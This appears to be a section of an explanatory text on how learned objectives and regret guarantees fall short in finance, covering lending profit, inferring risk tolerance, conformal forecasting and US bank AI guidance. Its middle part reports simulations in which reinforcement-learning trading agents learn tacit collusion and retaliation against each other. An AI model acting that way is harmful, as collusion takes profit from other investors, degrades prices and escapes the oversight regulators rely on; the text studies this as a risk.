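In finance, one party's gain is often another's loss, whereas doctors and patients mostly want the same outcome. A saver wants a good return without more risk than she can bear, and the firm managing her money also wants fees. A borrower wants a loan he can repay and a fair hearing if the bank refuses. Everyone who trades relies on prices that reflect what assets are worth. A regret bound has to be stated with one of these aims as the true reward, and it does not guarantee that the others are met.

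Suppose a bank can make 100 one-year loans of $1,000 to either of two groups. The first group pays 10 percent interest and has 2 defaults, while the second pays 40 percent and has 20. If defaulters repay nothing, the bank earns 98 × $1,100 − $100,000 = $7,800 from the first group and 80 × $1,400 − $100,000 = $12,000 from the second. A program that has learned the bank's profit objective perfectly will choose the second group, with zero regret, even though ten times as many people default.

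### Inferring risk tolerance from a portfolio

Even when only the client's intent matters, it is hard to measure. Robo-advisers, which are automated investment services, usually ask clients a few questions about risk and sort them into categories. Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, instead infer risk tolerance from what people already hold. Inverse optimisation assumes that a decision solves a known kind of problem, then searches for the missing number in that problem. Here the problem is the standard mean-variance model, in which an investor chooses the portfolio x that minimises

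½ xᵀQx − r cᵀx.

The list x gives the share of money in each asset, c gives the assets' expected returns, and Q describes how much those returns vary and move together. The first term measures risk and the second rewards return. The investor's risk tolerance is r, so a larger r means accepting more risk for the same expected gain.

Suppose an investor can hold only cash, with no return and no risk, and a share fund with an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent (a variance of 0.04). If her risk tolerance is r, she chooses the fraction x to put in the fund by minimising ½ × 0.04x² − r × 0.06x, which gives x = 1.5r. If she holds 60 percent in the fund, her risk tolerance must be 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4.

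Risk tolerance can change, so the algorithm of Yu and colleagues revises its estimate whenever it sees a new portfolio. At observation t, it picks the r that minimises

½(r − previous r)² + (λ/√t) × (distance between the observed portfolio and the best portfolio for r)².

If our investor moves to 75 percent in shares, which fits an r of 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.48 when the weight λ/√t is 1. The weight shrinks over time, so later portfolios move the estimate less.

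When the researchers generated portfolios from the formula with a known r, the method recovered r almost exactly. They also applied it to ten years of quarterly holdings from seven US mutual funds. The two funds that track the S&P 500 index had risk tolerances between 0.2 and 0.5, and the ranking of the seven funds was close to their ranking by beta, which measures how strongly a fund moves with the market. The researchers suggest that a robo-adviser could use these risk tolerances as reference points. A client who wants something between an index fund at 0.2 and a more aggressive fund at 0.5 might start at 0.4.

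### What the portfolio cannot reveal

Portfolios generated by the formula are an easy test because they fit the method's assumptions that investors are rational and make close to optimal choices. A real investor, however, may hold 60 percent in shares for several reasons.

| Why she holds 60 percent in shares | Her risk tolerance |
|---|---|
| She expects a 6 percent return and a 20 percent standard deviation | 0.4 |
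| She expects a return of only 3 percent | 0.8 |
| She expects a 30 percent standard deviation | 0.9 |
| She never changed the default in her pension plan | Unknown |

The ambiguity between goals and beliefs affects all learning from behaviour, and more quarters of the same holdings would not remove it. Limits on the portfolio hide information too, because an investor who has everything in shares and cannot borrow to buy more could have any risk tolerance above 0.67. The records also omit what she owns elsewhere, such as a house, and whether she needs the money next year.

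These gaps matter most when conditions change. If the standard deviation of shares doubles to 40 percent in a crisis, a program that assumes an r of 0.4 will cut her shares from 60 percent to 15 percent. This would dismay someone who wanted to hold 60 percent through good and bad years. The estimates can also become unreliable. When Yu and colleagues ran their method on nine computer-managed portfolios with fixed return targets, the inferred risk tolerance of three of them swung widely as markets fell sharply in March 2020. Portfolios with more assets also tended to get lower estimates, which the researchers attribute mainly to a numerical effect. Comparing a client who holds shares in ten companies with a fund that holds 500 therefore needs an adjustment, such as grouping shares by industry.

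### Trading agents that learn to collude

A trading firm's objective is much easier to specify than a saver's, because the firm wants profit and can measure it every day, but pursuing that objective can harm everyone else in the market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that each learn to maximise their own profit and found that they learn to collude without being told to.

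The traders know what an asset is worth before the rest of the market does. They profit by buying it when it is underpriced, but their buying raises its price. Suppose two of them know that an asset is worth $12 more than usual, and that each share they buy raises its price by $1.

| | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | $8 | $16 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3 | $6 | $18 |
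| One holds back, the other does not | 3 and 4.5 | $7.50 | $13.50 and $20.25 |

Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Collusion also makes the price less informative, because the price moves only $6 towards the asset's true value instead of $8.

In the simulation, two such traders face three other kinds of participant. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A second group buys whenever the price falls below its usual level, whatever the news. A market maker sets the price, trying to avoid both pricing errors and a large stock of unsold assets. The two informed traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of how good every order size seems in every situation, and after each trade it updates one entry:

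new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation).

The forgetting rate α was 0.01, and the discount factor ρ was 0.95. Each trader saw only the last price, the last value and the current value. It placed random orders often at first and then less and less often. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither trader had changed its strategy for a million periods.

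At every level of noise in the main experiments, the traders earned more than they would have under competition. In a market with little noise, they captured about 75 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make, which put their profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. The share was highest when noise was either very low or very high, because collusion arose in two different ways.

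With little noise, the traders learned to punish each other. Once their strategies had settled, the researchers disturbed the price with a burst of artificial orders. After a large enough shock, both traders bought and sold aggressively for about two periods, then returned to holding back. In the table, a trader who stops holding back gains $2.25 once, then loses $2 in each of the next two periods. More noise makes holding back harder to sustain because the traders see only the price, and a jump could come from cheating or chance.

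With a lot of noise, both traders learned to be too cautious. When a large order meets bad luck, the trader takes a big loss, lowers its estimate of how profitable that order size is, and stops using it, so the estimate stays too low. When the order meets good luck, the trader keeps using it until the luck averages out. Luck affects large orders most, so both traders end up avoiding them, as a cartel would want. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The profits came mainly from investors who ignore news under the first mechanism and from noise traders under the second.

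A learning guarantee would rule out only one of the two collusion mechanisms. Traders that punish each other are close to optimal, in the sense that neither could do much better by slightly changing its own strategy. Each firm could therefore prove that its trader has low regret without ending the collusion. The overcautious traders could earn more by placing larger orders, so a proof of near-optimality would rule out their kind of collusion.

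### Objections to the collusion result

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves write that there was no agreement, communication or intent. The lack of an agreement matters for competition law, which mostly targets agreements, but it does not affect what the other investors lose. If anything, it makes the problem harder for regulators, who would have no messages to find.

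A more serious objection is that the simulation is far from a real market. Dou and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Both traders used the same simple algorithm with the same settings, and their strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second during US trading hours, that is about 3 to 8,500 years, and a real market would change in that time.

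Faster algorithms weaken this objection. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more modern learning method could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or just over two trading days at the same pace. In 36 percent of runs, the algorithms punished undercutting enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. His algorithms set prices for two competing products with predictable demand, which is easier than trading against noise. Firms can also train their trading algorithms in a simulator first, though what the algorithms learn there may not carry over to trading against other firms' systems.

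The identical algorithms are less artificial than they look, because firms may buy similar systems from the same suppliers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can produce good prices from naive traders only if the traders' errors are independent, and agents trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. When Dou and colleagues let the traders choose their own forgetting rates, the traders could settle on cruder settings together, even though one of them could have gained by switching to a better setting.

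In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong simulated market makers that use deep reinforcement learning and found that the gap between their buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level.

The simulations show that a correctly learned profit objective can harm a market, but not how often this happens. A regulator could learn more by repeating the price-shock experiment on firms' own systems in a simulator and checking whether they retaliate.

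### Markets that change and react

Most of the guarantees so far assume that future cases resemble the recorded ones. Markets break this assumption because they change with laws, interest rates and world events, and because they react to the people trading in them, as other drivers react to a robotaxi.

A trading strategy that looks excellent in historical data can fail because the market reacts to it. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its price and only one trader knows. Based on past prices, recorded without this trader, the profit appears to be $12 per share, so buying 12 shares should earn $144. In reality, each share the trader buys raises the price of the whole order by $1, so buying 12 shares earns nothing. The best order is 6 shares, which earns $36. A theorem that bounds the error of the $12 estimate would be correct but would still lead to a bad order. Other traders may also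 notice a profitable pattern and trade on it until the profit disappears.

### Adaptive conformal inference

One response is to correct a forecast's error rate as errors appear, without trying to predict how the market will change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) does this for forecasts that give a range instead of a single number.

Ordinary conformal inference can turn any model's forecasts into ranges. To get a 90 percent range for tomorrow, a forecaster looks at the model's errors over, say, the last 1,250 days and finds the size that 90 percent of them stay below. The range is every value within that distance of tomorrow's forecast. If tomorrow's error is like a random draw from the same pool, the range will contain the true value about 90 percent of the time, however poor the model is. In a market crash, errors are much larger than those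 in the pool, so the ranges are too narrow.

The adaptive version replaces the fixed 10 percent with a setting αₜ that changes daily:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

The target miss rate α is 0.1, and errₜ is 1 if the true value falls outside today's range and 0 otherwise. With a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens tomorrow's range. A hit raises the setting by 0.0005, which narrows the range slightly, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

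The guarantee covers the average over T days:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

Its proof first shows that the setting αₜ stays within γ of the interval from 0 to 1. If αₜ falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next day cannot be a miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ exceeds 1, the range is empty, so the next day must be a miss and αₜ falls. The net change in αₜ is γ times the running difference between expected and actual misses, so that difference is limited too.

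This argument assumes nothing about the data, so the guarantee holds even after a crash, a new law or a change in how traders react to the forecast. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the limit is 181/T, which is 7.2 percentage points after 2,500 trading days (about ten years) but a useless 72 points after one year. The limit is loose mainly because it also allows for ranges that are too wide. The same reasoning shows that a forecaster who starts at 0.1 can have at most 21 more misses than expected, so a first year of 250 days would have at most 46 misses instead of 25.

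Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of individual stocks, measured as the square of each day's return. They refitted a standard forecasting model every day to the last 1,250 trading days and aimed for ranges that would contain the true value 90 percent of the time. With a fixed setting, coverage drifted far from 90 percent over two-year windows. The fixed method failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed as close to 90 percent as a random sequence with a true rate of 90 percent would. The paper shows four of the 12 stocks examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

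These ranges measured error as a proportion of the forecast. Coverage varied much more when they used the plain error instead, because plain errors grow whenever the market becomes more volatile.

### A correct average and a terrible month

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees a long-run miss rate, but worthless forecasts can meet the same guarantee. For example, a forecaster who gives a range covering every possible value on nine days out of every ten, and an empty range on the tenth, has a miss rate of exactly 10 percent. Adaptive conformal inference does much better than this in practice, but the guarantee does not ensure it.

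Misses may come in a row, which is a problem for investors. From a setting of 0.1, the method can miss 23 days in a row before the range becomes unlimited. If the setting has risen to 0.2 during a calm period, the method can miss 45 days in a row. A fund that trades with borrowed money might fail in the first week of such a run. The guarantee also covers only the number of misses, not their size, so a loss slightly outside the range counts the same as a loss ten times larger.

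Gibbs and Candès state that their long-run results give no information about coverage on a single day. They also prove that coverage is close to the target on average at each time step, but this result requires the market to follow a particular kind of random process and to change only slightly from one day to the next, which it does not do in a crash.

In lending, a bank may not find out for years whether a borrower will repay, but the update requires prompt feedback on whether the forecast was right. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes among the open problems.

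*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), by the same two researchers, tunes the step size γ as the data arrive, because a small γ corrects the ranges too slowly in a crisis and a large one makes them jump about in calm periods. The method provably does nearly as well as the best fixed step size over every stretch of a chosen length, which is closer to what an investor needs than an average over decades. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists several extensions, including one by Angelopoulos and colleagues that lets the step size shrink so that the ranges settle down when the market is stable. All these methods learn from misses, so they widen the range only after the first bad day. Whether a fund survives that day depends on how much it has at risk, which a firm can limit directly.

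### What US bank regulators ask for

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, supersedes the earlier letter, SR 11-7. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice in three parts. Validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The guidance also asks banks to consider risks that come from several models sharing the same data or assumptions, a weakness that trading agents trained alike would have. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still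 act against unsafe practices and breaches of law.

Banks compare a model's outcomes with its objectives and business use. A model that correctly predicts the bank's profit on loans at 40 percent interest would do well in this comparison, so other laws have to protect the borrower's interests.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers other learned models, such as those used for credit scoring. It does not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether a trading program that learns and places its own orders would count as agentic.

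The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announces the framework, takes its title from the federal government's current term for AI. The framework, OCC (2026), applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that controls should be stronger where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

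The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that examples in the OCC's AI framework put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. According to the National Law Review, examiners may ask whether the people overseeing a system have the time, information and authority to stop it, and whether the system has controls such as rate limits and kill switches. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that checking a system once may not be enough if updates or new prompts change its behaviour. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

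Neither document requires a bank to prove that a learned objective matches anyone's intent. The regulators rely instead on validation, monitoring and the power to intervene. This approach suits markets that change so quickly that a proof about last year's data would be of little use.

### Duties to find the best

Some duties in finance compare a firm with the best it could have done. Best execution, for example, requires a US broker to use reasonable diligence in seeking the most favourable price. Suppose a customer wants to sell 10,000 shares, and buyers on different exchanges are offering $50.00 a share for 4,000 of them and $49.99 a share for the rest. The best available total is $499,940. A broker who sells them all at $49.95 gets $499,500, so the regret is $440.

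Order execution is one of the few settings where regret can be measured directly, but only for small orders. Selling a million shares moves the price, and nobody can observe what would have happened had the broker sold more slowly. The broker then has to compare average costs over many orders, as a hospital compares groups of patients.

The duty to search for less discriminatory lending models is a weaker duty of the same kind. US fair-lending law has long allowed challenges to a lending model that rejects one group much more often than another, even if nobody intended it. A lender could defend the model by showing that it served a legitimate business need, but could still lose if another model would serve that need with a smaller gap. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of one group and 42 percent of another, with a default rate of 4.0 percent. If a retrained model approves 57 and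 51 percent with a default rate of 4.1 percent, a lender under this duty has a strong reason to switch. If the lender only had to keep defaults below a fixed limit, such as 5 percent, it could keep the first model.

Nobody can show that the second model is the best possible, but a lender can search through thousands of candidates and keep the one with the smallest gap among those that predict defaults well enough. The data for this search are incomplete because lenders see repayments only from people they approved.

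Lenders are now under less pressure to search for less discriminatory credit models. Federal agencies have pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact law since an executive order in April 2025. The OCC (2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models when it adopted the new model risk guidance.

### Where limits are enough

A cap on losses and positions provides most of the protection for a firm's own trading. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. A hard limit that blocked orders once the firm's position passed a set size would have prevented most of the loss without needing any information about the software's objective. US rules already required brokers to have such controls, but Knight's were inadequate. Such a cap also limits losses on the first day of a crash,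 before adaptive ranges have widened. It does not prevent collusion, because traders that collude by trading less place smaller orders, which stay within the cap.

The suitability rule, which requires an investment to fit the client's circumstances, also sets a threshold. Since 2020, a stricter standard has required US brokers advising ordinary investors to act in the client's best interest. This includes considering reasonable alternatives, but brokers do not have to find the best investment.

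Under the mean-variance model, a threshold seems reasonable for risk. For example, a client with $100,000 and a true risk tolerance of 0.5 should hold 75 percent in shares. If a robo-adviser estimates her risk tolerance at 0.4 and puts 60 percent in shares, her loss is equivalent to only about $90 a year, because portfolios close to the best one are almost as good. If her true risk tolerance is 0.1, she should hold 15 percent in shares, and the same 60 percent portfolio loses her the equivalent of about $4,050 a year. A suitability check that catches large mismatches therefore prevents most of the harm, even if the adviser's estimate of risk tolerance is imprecise.

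Each extra dollar a firm earns in fees comes straight from the client. If two funds track the same index and one charges 1 percentage point more, choosing the more expensive one costs a client with $100,000 to invest up to $1,000 a year. The adviser can find the cheaper fund by comparing their listed fees.
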